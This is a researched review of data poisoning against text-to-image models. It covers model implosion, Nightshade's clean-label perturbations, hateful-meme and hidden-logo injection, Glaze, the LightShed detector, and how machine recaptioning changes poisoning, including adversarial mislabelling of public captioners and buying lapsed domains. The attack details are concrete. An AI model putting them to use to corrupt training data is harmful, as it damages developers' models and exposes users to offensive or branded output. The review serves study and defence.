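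The total amount of poison was large. For 250 concepts, the team used 25,000 poison samples, which is a fifth of the combined data if the update contained 100,000 clean pairs and a third if it contained 50,000. When a model was trained from scratch on a million pairs, poison samples for 500 concepts made up only about 5% of the data, and the score fell from 0.31 to 0.24.

Some of the same researchers later tried to explain the effect, which they call model implosion. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on cross-attention, the part of the model that connects words in a prompt to regions of the picture. They treat the captions as one network and the images as another, with links between similar items in each. They then model training as matching the two networks, with the image-caption pairs as fixed points.

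They measure how hard the matching is with a quantity called alignment difficulty. For N pairs of an image x and a caption y:

AD = (α/N) · Σ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

D is a distance between 0 and 1, computed with CLIP. The first sum, over all image-caption pairs, measures how badly each caption fits its image. The second sum compares every pair with every other and is large when similar images have dissimilar captions or the reverse. The weight α, which the team set to 0.8, balances the two sums.

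A picture of a chandelier captioned "bird" increases the first sum because the caption doesn't fit the image. It can also increase the second, because the picture resembles other pictures of chandeliers while its caption resembles the captions of bird pictures.

Poisoning one concept barely changes a dataset's total alignment difficulty, which can rise by only about 0.008 if poison makes up 1% of the data. The model can learn the poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one, so it draws a good chandelier when someone asks for a bird. Ding and colleagues confirmed this with five models, each trained with one poisoned concept and 1% poison. Images matched their prompts about 12% of the time for the poisoned concepts and 83% of the time for others.

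Contradictions accumulate as more concepts are poisoned. Poisoned pairs teach the model to associate "bird" with chandeliers, "apple" with hats and "fish" with bicycles, while clean pairs still teach the correct meanings. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model eventually can't represent all these associations and settles on unrecognizable averages of them. They prove that alignment difficulty can rise with the number of poisoned concepts in a simplified case where concepts do not overlap. The claim that high difficulty causes implosion is a conjecture, and their theory does not predict at what point a model will fail.

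To test the idea, the researchers updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 pairs, including 40 poison samples for each targeted concept. They then generated five images for each of 1,000 common nouns, half of which they had not poisoned. They counted an image as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images passed.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison in the update | Accurate images, dirty-label (AD) | Accurate images, clean-label (AD) |
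|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% (0.441) | 90% (0.441) |
| 100 | 8% | 65% (0.470) | 73% (0.446) |
| 250 | 20% | 43% (0.515) | 62% (0.453) |
| 500 | 40% | 36% (0.592) | 57% (0.465) |

Poisoning degraded images of unpoisoned concepts about as much as images of poisoned ones. After 500 dirty-label attacks, 34% of images were accurate for unpoisoned concepts and 37% for poisoned ones. Poisoning 500 less common nouns did nearly as much damage to other words as poisoning the 500 most common nouns, so an attacker doesn't need to target popular prompts.

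Within each column, accuracy falls as alignment difficulty rises, as the theory predicts. The relationship does not hold across columns. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts gave a lower alignment difficulty than dirty-label poison in 100, but fewer accurate images. This is probably because the team computed the distances with CLIP, and the perturbations hardly change how CLIP encodes an image. The measure therefore understates the mismatch between a clean-label sample's caption and the features the image model extracts from its image.

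The main experiment also can't separate the effects of the number of poisoned concepts and the amount of poison, because both rose together. A smaller test on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, helps to distinguish them. The team added 3,000 mislabelled images for each poisoned category. With eight categories poisoned, almost a third of the training data was mislabelled, but the model still drew the two clean categories correctly 87% of the time. A large share of poison was not enough to cause implosion when the model had only ten categories to learn.

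The model did implode on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The team updated it with 5,000 pairs from 100 categories. Accuracy for unpoisoned categories fell from 74% to 57% when half the pairs were false, and to 19% when all were. Implosion seems to require a varied vocabulary and a large share of poison spread across it.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were more fragile. In SDXL, 100 poisoned concepts reduced accuracy from 88% to 56%, and many images from the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 were single blocks of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the component that turns the model's internal numbers into pictures handles unfamiliar input poorly in these versions. In models they trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs, 500 poisoned concepts also reduced accuracy, from 76% to 52%.

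A developer whose model has imploded is better off returning to an earlier copy than trying to repair it. Ding and colleagues started with a model at 57% accuracy and continued training it on 30,000 clean pairs. Its accuracy reached only 73%, with little improvement after the first 10,000 pairs.

A large commercial model is much more likely to lose one concept than to implode. The smallest share of poisoned images in the main experiment was 8% of the update, which would be 80 million images in a training run on a billion. Many people working independently could poison a large number of images in total, but each concept in these experiments had one fixed replacement. Unless artists agreed on replacements in advance, they might choose different ones for the same word, and their poisoned images would partly cancel one another out.

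### Unsafe images and hidden logos

Poisoning can also make a model produce offensive pictures from harmless prompts. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, updated Stable Diffusion 2 with variants of four hateful internet memes, captioned "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". Twenty samples were enough for every meme they tried, and five were enough in some cases. Safety filters offer limited protection because they often classify such memes as harmless. One classifier was over 90% accurate at detecting unsafe images in general, but only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

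These numbers are far lower than those of Shan and colleagues because the attacker in this study controls the training. The team trained on the false pairs alone, 40 times over, with no clean images of cats to counteract them. This could happen if a company downloaded a tampered model or hired a dishonest contractor to train one. The numbers are a poor guide to how many memes an outsider would have to post online.

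The study's other finding does apply to web scraping. Prompts that the team had not targeted also began to produce the memes, especially those closest in meaning to the targeted prompt. Shan and colleagues found the same spread from "dog" to words such as "puppy" and "husky". Developers therefore can't avoid the damage by replacing a poisoned word in users' prompts with a synonym. The spread also makes the attack easier to notice, since more users see wrong pictures.

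Wu, Yu and colleagues limited the spread by also training the model on correct pairs for a similar concept, and the correction carried over to other nearby words. For one meme, this reduced the attack's damage to overall image quality by 82%. An attacker who can add only a few images to a scraped dataset would presumably find it harder to limit the spread this way, because the developer's own data also affects the neighbouring concepts.

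Another aim is to insert advertising into pictures unrelated to the brand. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places a company's logo on objects such as backpacks in ordinary photographs and leaves the captions unchanged. Because the captions never mention the logo, the model learns that pictures tend to contain it, rather than associating it with a particular word.

In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that didn't mention it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model generated from unrelated prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". They then tested eight invented logos and six real ones, and report high success rates with little loss of image quality. The same method could be used to spread hate symbols.

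In one attack scenario, the attacker wants a logo to appear in generated images whatever the prompt. They prepare a dataset and upload it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where hobbyists and small firms look for training images, so they control a large part of the data. Concept sparsity would not help someone who tried this through a web scrape, because the logo would have to compete with every image in the dataset, not just those of one concept. A few hundred branded photographs among a billion would be too few for the model to reproduce the logo often.

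## Poisoned images that keep a correct caption

A false caption is easy to catch, because a person or a program can compare it with the picture. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago designed Nightshade to pass that comparison. A Nightshade image of a dog looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but a model that trains on it learns some of the features of a cat. Nightshade needs far fewer images than an attack that uses only false captions. The team published the method in October 2023 and released a free program for artists in January 2024.

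### Why ordinary false pairs partly cancel out

Each training pair slightly changes the model's weights. Suppose a poisoner captions a photograph of a cat on a sofa "our dog at the beach". The pair shifts what the model draws for "dog" towards cats, but also towards sofas, and it affects what the model draws for "beach". A second false pair might show a cat in a garden, with a caption about a dog's birthday. Both pairs shift "dog" towards cats, but only the first shifts it towards sofas and only the second towards gardens. Over hundreds of such pairs, the side effects largely cancel out, and only the shared shift towards cats builds up.

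To make each sample add as much as possible to that shared shift, Shan and colleagues chose captions that were mostly about the targeted concept. For the replacement, they used an existing image generator to make plain, typical pictures, such as a cat and little else. They also reasoned that the replacement should have little to do with the target, because the model's error on each pair is then larger, and a larger error produces a larger shift during training.

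### How a picture of a dog teaches a model about cats

Nightshade's perturbation targets the network that compresses each training picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features. If x is a photograph of a dog, a is a typical picture of a cat and δ is the perturbation, the software looks for the δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

D(F(x + δ), F(a))

F converts a picture into features, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. The software must also keep δ below a limit, which the team set using a measure of how different two pictures look to people. The resulting photograph still shows a dog, but its features are close to those of a cat. Since the model receives only the features, it trains on something like a cat with the caption "dog".

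A person checking a poisoned image against its caption still sees a dog. CLIP and the captioners built on similar models usually recognize a dog too, because they convert pictures into features in their own ways. Shan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to match pictures with text relies on the general content of a scene, while a network that must later rebuild the picture has to record fine detail. A change in fine detail can therefore mislead the network that rebuilds the picture while barely affecting the model that matches it with text.

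The developers, quoted by MediaNama (2024), say that cropping, compressing, screenshotting or adding noise to the image does not remove the effect. They also warn that the changes are easier to see on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

### Results on four models

The team tested Nightshade on the same concepts and models it had used to test plain false captions. The poison success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 poison samples and above 84% with 200.

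On SDXL, 100 samples gave a rate of 85%. With plain false captions, it had taken about 750 samples to reach a similar rate on the finished models. The paper's abstract says that fewer than 100 samples can corrupt an SDXL prompt, which is fair if corruption includes images of distorted dogs as well as images of clear cats.

The SDXL figures come from the same kind of small update as before, in which 100 poison samples would roughly match the number of clean "dog" images, so the figures do not apply to training on a billion images.

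The damage also spread to related concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL and measured the success rate on about 2,000 concepts. They grouped these by their distance from the poisoned concept in the model's text encoder, which converts prompts into numbers.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
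| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The poisoning damaged about 18 neighbouring concepts nearly as much as the target, and about 50 more partly. The 5% to 6% for all other concepts is no higher than the error rate a clean model can have. The damage also spread to prompts that share a theme with the target but are not synonyms for it. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on prompts for a dragon, a castle from *The Lord of the Rings* and paintings by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan.

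Poisoned concepts remained poisoned in longer prompts, such as those asking for the object in a particular colour or setting. When a prompt combined two poisoned concepts, both effects appeared in the same picture.

The SDXL model that collapsed after attacks on 250 concepts performed worse than an image generator from 2017 on standard measures of image quality and how well images match the prompt.

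### Transfer to other models

An artist rarely knows which model a scraper will train, so the poison has to work on models other than the one used to compute it. Shan and colleagues computed poisoned samples with each of their four models and trained the others on them. The success rate fell somewhat but stayed above 70% with 200 samples. They attribute the attack's success across models to similarities in how the models are built.

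Wu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, expect little transfer. The disagreement matters more now than in 2023 because developers have since released models with new designs and compression networks. The original tests can't show whether a perturbation computed for Stable Diffusion still shifts a picture's features in a 2026 model.

### The defences that the team tried

Shan and colleagues tested four ways a developer might protect a model, using 300 poison samples per concept. For the two filters in the table below, they accepted a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, a developer would discard 100 million clean images from a dataset of a billion.

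| Defence | Poison samples found | Fall in poison success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs on which a clean model makes large errors | 47% | less than 5% |
| Discard pairs whose image and caption match poorly | 47% | less than 4% |
| Replace every caption with one from the captioner BLIP | not applicable | less than 6% |

The filters found almost half of the poisoned samples but hardly helped. The first filter left 159 of 300 samples, more than Nightshade needs in an experiment of this size. The advantage of a correct caption is clearest with the second filter, which found 89% of the dirty-label samples at the same false positive rate.

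New captions had little effect because BLIP usually described what people would see. It wrote a caption about a dog for a poisoned picture of a dog, so the image still had the kind of caption required for the attack to work.

The fourth idea was to look for concepts that had suddenly become more common, which only works if the normal frequency of each concept is stable. The team drew pairs of random 500,000-entry samples from LAION-5B and found that about a fifth of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two samples in a pair. The poison changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 90% of the concepts they attacked in the model trained from scratch.

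All four defences were general. A developer who has the Nightshade program can use it to make thousands of examples and build a detector specifically for Nightshade, which is a much harder test for the poison.

### Making unlicensed images more expensive

In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the team says Nightshade is meant to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a realistic alternative, not to destroy image generators. According to Scientific American, Ben Zhao, the computer scientist who leads the project, likewise reasons that companies may prefer to pay for image rights if scraped images take time and money to clean.

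The team thinks this could work for two reasons. Image owners don't know which sites a developer will scrape or when, but a potent poison can succeed even if the developer collects only a small part of what they post. Poison would also be hard to screen out. Any detector would have to run on hundreds of millions of images, so even a few seconds for each would be expensive, and new kinds of poison would require new detectors.

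Owners could also divide the work. In the paper's example, Disney might treat its own pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on how to poison a shared subject such as mermaids. Independent artists would find it harder to agree on shared replacements.

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would help artists even if developers could detect every treated image, because discarding those images would make it an enforceable "do not train" label. That suits an artist who mainly wants to stay out of the dataset, but it is less useful to one who wants to be paid, since a developer who can cheaply discard treated images and keep the rest has little reason to negotiate. The economic argument depends on whether screening scraped images costs more than licensing others, and the team did not compare the two.

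### Glaze and the imitation of one artist's style

The same laboratory released an earlier tool, Glaze, in March 2023. People often confuse it with Nightshade because both alter pictures in ways that are hard to see, but Glaze deals with a different threat. Anyone can continue training a finished model on a small set of one illustrator's pictures to get a version that imitates the illustrator on request. The University of Chicago's page on Glaze calls this style mimicry and says it takes commissions away from artists and damages their reputations.

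Glaze changes an artwork so that a model detects a different style in it. A glazed charcoal portrait still looks realistic to people, but a model may extract the features of an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who trains a model on the artist's glazed work gets poor imitations. According to the same page, Glaze has little or no effect on styles a model already learned in its original training, such as Impressionism or the look of a popular anime series.

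The tools therefore protect different people. Glaze helps a single artist who treats all of their own work, even if no one else uses it. Nightshade changes what a model draws for a common word, so it needs many treated pictures from many people, and everyone whose work a developer might scrape shares the benefit. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* describes Glaze as defensive and Nightshade as a group's offensive weapon.

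Nightshade alone does not protect an artist's style from imitation. In its release notes, *Download Nightshade*, the University of Chicago team advised artists whose style others might copy not to post images treated only with Nightshade. It recommended applying Glaze afterwards, though this could leave more visible marks.

### How many people use the tools

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). Glaze had 2.2 million downloads by then. Zhao later said Glaze had five million in its first 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* puts Glaze's total at almost seven million. On the LightShed project's website, researchers who study the two tools' weaknesses cite more than 8.8 million downloads for both combined. If these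 last two counts date from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million.

Download counts don't show how much poison is in any training set. One person may download several versions, try the program once and never post the result, while another treats a whole portfolio. Glaze's makers can't count treated images either, because the program doesn't send pictures back to them. A treated picture enters a training set only if a crawler collects it and it passes the developer's filters. Most of the downloads are also of Glaze, which its makers designed to disrupt imitation of single artists, not to change what a large model draws for ordinary words.

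A calculation with invented inputs gives a sense of the scale. Suppose each of two million Nightshade downloads led to ten posted pictures, and a developer collected one in ten of them in a dataset of a billion images:

2,000,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 2,000,000 images, or 0.2% of the dataset

In the Nightshade team's experiment with a model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal in number to about 2% of the clean images related to a concept. If people had applied Nightshade to pictures of every subject equally often, the share would be about 0.2%. But digital artists draw dragons far more often than dishwashers, so the share could exceed 2% for a few subjects and be close to zero for the rest. The 0.2% estimate relies on invented numbers because nobody has published real ones.

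### LightShed

In August 2025, researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented *LightShed*, a tool that recognises treated images and cleans them (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025). Anyone can download the protection programs, so the researchers used them to produce their own treated images and trained a model to recognise the traces.

The detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean images in the test. It also worked on images altered by Glaze and several similar tools, and a single model could recognise more than one kind of perturbation. Foerster and colleagues report that it could then remove the perturbations effectively.

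If a developer detects a poisoned picture and discards it, the artist's work stays out of the training set, which is part of what Nightshade's makers want. Removing the poison is worse for them, because the developer can then train on the picture as if it had never been treated. The artist isn't paid for that use and has accepted slightly visible marks on the picture without any benefit.

LightShed's perfect score on clean test images also doesn't guarantee that it would make no mistakes on a billion. If its true false positive rate were 0.01%, a test on a few thousand pictures could easily fail to show it, but the tool would wrongly flag about 100,000 images in a billion. A developer could easily do without those images, and having to run the tool on every picture is a greater burden. If one image in a thousand were treated, LightShed would miss about 200 of the million treated images, too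 few to matter for almost any concept.

Nightshade's makers could change the program to leave different traces. Whoever runs the detector would then need new examples, which they could make as soon as the new version came out. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why small changes might not be enough. It attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure that existing perturbations share, and its experiments explore less regular ones.

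A developer might not need a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models can defeat many kinds of protection. These models are widely available, and developers can use them without collecting treated examples.

When Nightshade's makers released the program, they warned that it was unlikely to stay effective for long because AI companies would find ways around it. Their argument did not depend on permanent protection. A perturbation that worked for two years could still damage models trained during that time, and a detector developed later would not repair them.

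Foerster and colleagues say they want to help artists get better tools. They give the program's code only to researchers who request it. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk.

### Objections that apply only to Glaze

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed criticism of protective perturbations. It tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. The researchers applied simple, widely available processing to protected pictures, trained models on them to imitate the artists, and asked people to judge the imitations. They concluded that a copier could easily bypass all three tools, and that the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

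Their argument about timing is as important as the experiment. An artist chooses a protection once, before posting a picture, but a copier can save the picture and wait years for a better way around the protection. Updating Glaze helps protect new work but can't change copies that people have already saved.

Spawning had reached a similar conclusion in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, where it said it had bypassed the first version of Glaze in less than an hour. The company runs a rival scheme that lets artists opt out of AI training, so it had an interest in the result, though it shared its findings with Glaze's developers. Researchers who published a method called IMPRESS in late 2023 also claimed it could clean glazed images, but Glaze's developers questioned how they had tested it.

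The University of Chicago team accepted more of Hönig and colleagues' findings. In a published reply, it confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, and it released version 2.1 with stronger protection. It also said that the attack replaces much of the original picture along with the perturbation, which harms faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The team acknowledged that artists who work in smooth styles, such as anime and cartoons, remain more vulnerable.

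The two groups disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Chicago team compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which people use even though attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison holds for pictures an artist hasn't posted yet, and an artist may reasonably prefer a year of protection to none. But it fails for pictures a copier has already saved, because updating Glaze can't protect them the way an antivirus update protects files already on a computer.

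These results apply only partly to Nightshade. Someone imitating one illustrator needs perhaps a few dozen pictures and can process each one carefully, checking the result by eye. A developer with a billion pictures has to process them all automatically or find the treated ones first, without damaging the clean ones. Glaze also has to fail only once for a copier to succeed, while Nightshade needs only some of its images to get through, and its makers expect developers to miss many. LightShed's high detection rate is therefore a more serious problem for Nightshade than anything in the work of Hönig and colleagues.

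### No independent replication and no reported damage

Nobody outside the Chicago laboratory appears to have published a replication of Nightshade's main experiment, in which a small number of samples changes what SDXL draws. The later study of model implosion also used clean-label poison, but some of the same people worked on it. LightShed used Nightshade images made with the public program, but its main result concerns recognising those images, not how many of them it would take to change a model.

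No developer appears to have reported a model damaged by Nightshade or Glaze. This is only weak evidence that no damage has occurred, because a company would have little reason to announce that artists had spoiled its product, and its engineers might mistake a poisoned concept for one the model had learned badly. They would notice a problem more easily in a finished model than in a dataset, where a treated picture looks like any other.

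The closest thing on record to a developer's view comes from *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit that artists brought in California. The artists wanted Zhao as an expert witness with access to confidential material, including training datasets. Stability AI and the other defendants objected, and their lawyers stressed in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025) that the stated purpose of Zhao's tools is to poison and disrupt AI image models.

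Magistrate Judge Cisneros sided with the companies in July 2025. She found that Zhao was "in functional competition with Defendants" because his tools make their models less reliable, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (2025). Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, upheld her decision in August, but Zhao could still testify without the confidential material.

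The ruling shows that the companies regard the tools as a threat worth fighting in court, but not that the tools have harmed anyone's model. Cisneros relied on Zhao's own statement that a model trained on enough treated images might, for example, draw a leather purse when someone asks for a cow. The decision also keeps one of the people best able to recognise treated images from looking for them in the defendants' datasets.

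## Why developers use machine-written captions, and what this changes for poisoning

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained them on the text that websites attached to images. Since the second half of 2023, most developers have used a captioning model to write new captions. They switched to get better pictures, but the change also affects which poison samples still work.

### What was wrong with alt text

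Alt text tells a visitor what an image is for, which is often different from what it shows. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) describes how the alt text of a portrait can name the sitter and the photographer without mentioning the person's clothes, pose or surroundings. A model trained on that portrait and its alt text learns little about the words for those things.

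*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's paper on its image generator DALL-E 3, lists other common gaps in web captions. The captions often leave out background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen. They also tend to omit the number, position, size and colour of things, and any words visible in the picture. Some captions are advertisements. The alt text for one photograph of a bathtub read "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

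In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) point out that developers who filter out badly matched image-text pairs discard 60% to 90% of the images they collected, including many good pictures with useless text. A captioner can make those pictures usable by writing new text for them. In a sample of web images, the average CLIP similarity between image and text was 0.208 for the original text and 0.251 for captions from BLIP2, a public captioner.

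People also rated machine-written captions higher than alt text. Segalis and colleagues asked raters to score captions for 100 images from 1 to 5 for how accurate and complete they were. Alt text averaged 2.9, short machine-written captions 3.6 and long ones 4.3.

Captioners do this well even though many of them learned from web captions themselves. Segalis and colleagues suggest that describing a picture may be easier than drawing one, and that captioners may benefit from being larger, training for longer or building on language models. Captioners still need some correction. OpenAI's first captioner left out details, as alt text does, until the team trained it further on a small set of detailed descriptions. Segalis and colleagues corrected Google's captioner PaLI with human-written captions for only 100 images.

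### How much the models improved

To measure the benefit, Segalis and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10 million LAION photographs with captions from PaLI. They trained a control model on the same photographs with the original alt text. The table compares both with the unmodified model. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The other columns give the share of images that human raters judged to follow the prompt, first for captions of everyday photographs and then for deliberately difficult prompts.

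| Further training | FID | Success, everyday prompts | Success, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.87 | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| With alt text | 17.53 | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| With machine-written captions | 14.84 | 48.1% | 22.1% |

The control model improved only slightly on two measures and got worse on the third, so most of the gain came from the captions. An even mix of short and long captions gave the best results. Short captions made the images more realistic, and long ones helped the model include the right objects in the right places. The team did not try mixing alt text back in.

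Betker and colleagues at OpenAI trained otherwise identical models on different captions, each on a billion images, counting repeats. Models trained on 95% machine-written captions produced images that matched web captions slightly better and detailed descriptions much better. The team then compared blends of 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% machine-written captions. They dropped the 65% blend halfway through because it was far behind. The 95% blend scored best, so they used 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones for DALL-E 3.

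The team kept the 5% because an image model learns the patterns in its captioner's writing. If every caption begins with "a" or ends with a full stop, the model may perform badly on prompts that don't. Including captions by many different people makes such patterns less uniform. Betker and colleagues warn that a captioner's writing may have other, hard-to-detect patterns that the image model will also learn.

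Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping much more of the original text, though they trained CLIP models, not image generators. With a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, their best method kept the web caption for the 30% of pairs in which image and caption matched best. It gave the other images BLIP2 captions and discarded the pairs that still matched poorly. This beat the best method that used only web captions by 2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 points on average across 38 tests.

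The benefit on ImageNet shrank as the dataset grew, from 2.5 points with 400 million pairs to 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is partly because machine-written captions vary less. Each one describes its picture better than a web caption does, but a large collection of them contains fewer different nouns and phrases.

### How widely developers have adopted captioners

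Captioners spread quickly among the 13 models surveyed by Wu and colleagues. Of the ten models with useful documentation, only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, both from 2022, did not use a captioner. The other eight, from DALL-E 3 in August 2023 to Nvidia's SANA in October 2024, all used one. OpenAI and Google built their own captioners. The remaining six models, from Huawei, Kuaishou, Tencent, Stability AI and Nvidia, used captioners that anyone can download.

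Four technical reports from Chinese companies extend the survey into 2025 and 2026. Three come from Alibaba: the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and *Z-Image* (2025), which describes a smaller, 6-billion-parameter model. The fourth is Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*.

| Model | Images | Captioner | Check that image and text match |
|---|---|---|---|
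| Qwen-Image | Billions | Qwen2.5-VL given as an example | Two CLIP-type models score the web captions |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Nearly 5 billion, from over 10 billion | Tencent's own system, not named | Compares names in the caption with those that separate software finds in the image |
| Z-Image | Search index with billions of entries | Own vision-language model | A Chinese version of CLIP scores the alt text |
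| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Not given | Not named | CLIP scores the pairs |

All four models use machine-written captions, but only the first report points to a captioner that outsiders can download. Four reports from two companies are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that the largest developers increasingly write captions with their own tools, and that the reliance on public captioners found in the earlier survey may now be more typical of smaller developers.

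Open datasets still use public captioners. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image models, captions each image with three public captioners (Florence-2, ShareGPT4V and InternVL3) and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Captions have also become longer and more specialised. Tencent's range from about 30 to 1,000 words, in English and Chinese. Qwen-Image-2.0 has four kinds: general descriptions, transcriptions of images full of text, structured accounts of diagrams, and "knowledge captions" that add background information not visible in the picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* advises new developers that a few months of work on captions will almost always improve a model more than the same time spent on its design. Developers are therefore unlikely to return to alt text, whatever the effect on security.

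### What happens to each form of poison

Wu and colleagues compare how well the three forms of poison work when a captioner describes every image. The table uses their example of an attacker who wants a model to draw statues when someone asks for a cat.

| Form | What people see | What the captioner writes | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Statue | "Statue" | The correct meaning of "statue" |
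| Clean-label | Cat | "Cat" | Features of a statue for "cat" |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Statue | "Cat" | To draw a statue for "cat" |

Recaptioning stops dirty-label poison because the captioner isn't given the attacker's text, but the protection depends on how much web text the developer keeps. Each time DALL-E 3's training program used an image, it chose at random between the original caption and the machine-written one, with a 5% chance of choosing the original. At that rate, 1,000 mislabelled pictures of statues would produce an average of 50 false pairs in one pass through the data. A poisoner would need twenty times as many images to produce the same number of false pairs as without recaptioning, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but less so for someone who controls tens of thousands of web addresses.

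The mix Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeps more web text but is probably safer, because it keeps a web caption only if it is among those that best match their images. A statue labelled "cat" would normally score too low, and BLIP2 would then describe the statue correctly.

Qwen-Image's training data is divided into three groups by caption type: web captions, machine-written captions, and captions that combine the two. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* doesn't give the size of each group, but it says the developers kept web captions because they help the model handle short prompts and contain names the captioner can't supply, such as those of plants and cartoon characters.

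Recaptioning protects common words much better than rare names. A captioner can correct a false "cat" caption because it can recognize cats. If a website attaches the name of an obscure orchid to a picture of a different orchid, the captioner may only be able to write "a purple orchid", and a CLIP filter may not detect the error either. Rare names also have the fewest clean images, so a poisoner needs the fewest false ones.

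Shan and colleagues found that recaptioning had little effect on Nightshade's clean-label poison. Recaptioning may even help artists who use Nightshade. A treated picture of a dog posted with the alt text "our week in Wales" contributes little to an attack on "dog", but a captioner will add the word "dog" to the caption.

Machine captioning also adds the word "dog" to the captions of clean pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that machine-written captions are longer on average and that a larger share of their words name visible things. A recaptioned dataset should therefore contain more clean pairs that mention dogs, and an attacker would need more poison of any kind to outweigh them. Nobody appears to have repeated Shan and colleagues' count of concept frequencies on recaptioned data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

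Adversarial mislabelling works only if the developer recaptions the images, because the captioner produces the false caption. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the attack worked on 71% to 93% of images, depending on the captioner and the image collection.

Unlike the maker of clean-label poison, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the image model the developer will train, because the harm comes from the false caption.

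### More control for the buyer of a lapsed domain

Adversarial mislabelling also removes a limit on split-view poisoning. On the figures from Carlini and colleagues, $60 a year would buy control of 40,800 images in LAION-400M, but not of their captions. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, and the buyer chose domains without regard to captions, only about 41 of those images would be useful against the word "dog":

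40,800 × 0.001 ≈ 41

If the developer replaces the listed captions with machine-written ones, the buyer could try to get a caption about dogs for all 40,800 images. A 71% success rate would produce about 29,000 false pairs. In this case, recaptioning gives a skilled attacker roughly 700 times as many useful images for the same money. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a buyer attacking a dataset with web captions would look for domains whose captions mention dogs.

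A developer can restore part of the limit by checking the old caption against the image before writing a new one. *Z-Image* describes such a check, in which software compares each image with its alt text and discards poor matches before the captioner describes the images selected for training. A picture of a statue would probably fail this check if its address was listed with a caption for a sofa.

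The buyer could respond by serving a perturbed sofa from the sofa's address, a perturbed car from the car's, and so on. But the poisoned images would then show many different things under the word "dog" and would partly cancel one another out. Someone who posts new images avoids this problem because they can truthfully write "statue" in the alt text of every perturbed statue.

To block dirty-label poison, developers also have to recaption images after downloading them. Some datasets come with machine-written captions, such as LAION-COCO, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as 600 million images from LAION-5B with captions from BLIP. If a developer uses the supplied captions but downloads the images from their web addresses, a stranger can replace the images after they were captioned. The captions then mislabel the new images, just as alt text would, and dirty-label poison works again without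 any perturbation.

### Many models, few captioners

Several developers may use the same public captioner, so an image that causes it to produce a false caption can end up in several training sets with that caption. Wu and colleagues name LLaVA, CogVLM and xGen-MM as captioners used to prepare data for image models.

Public weights also let the attacker test each image before posting it. Anyone can download the captioner, compute a perturbation with it on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and read the resulting caption. The attacker can then change or leave out images that fail. A Nightshade user has no equivalent test, because the model they hope to affect usually doesn't exist yet.

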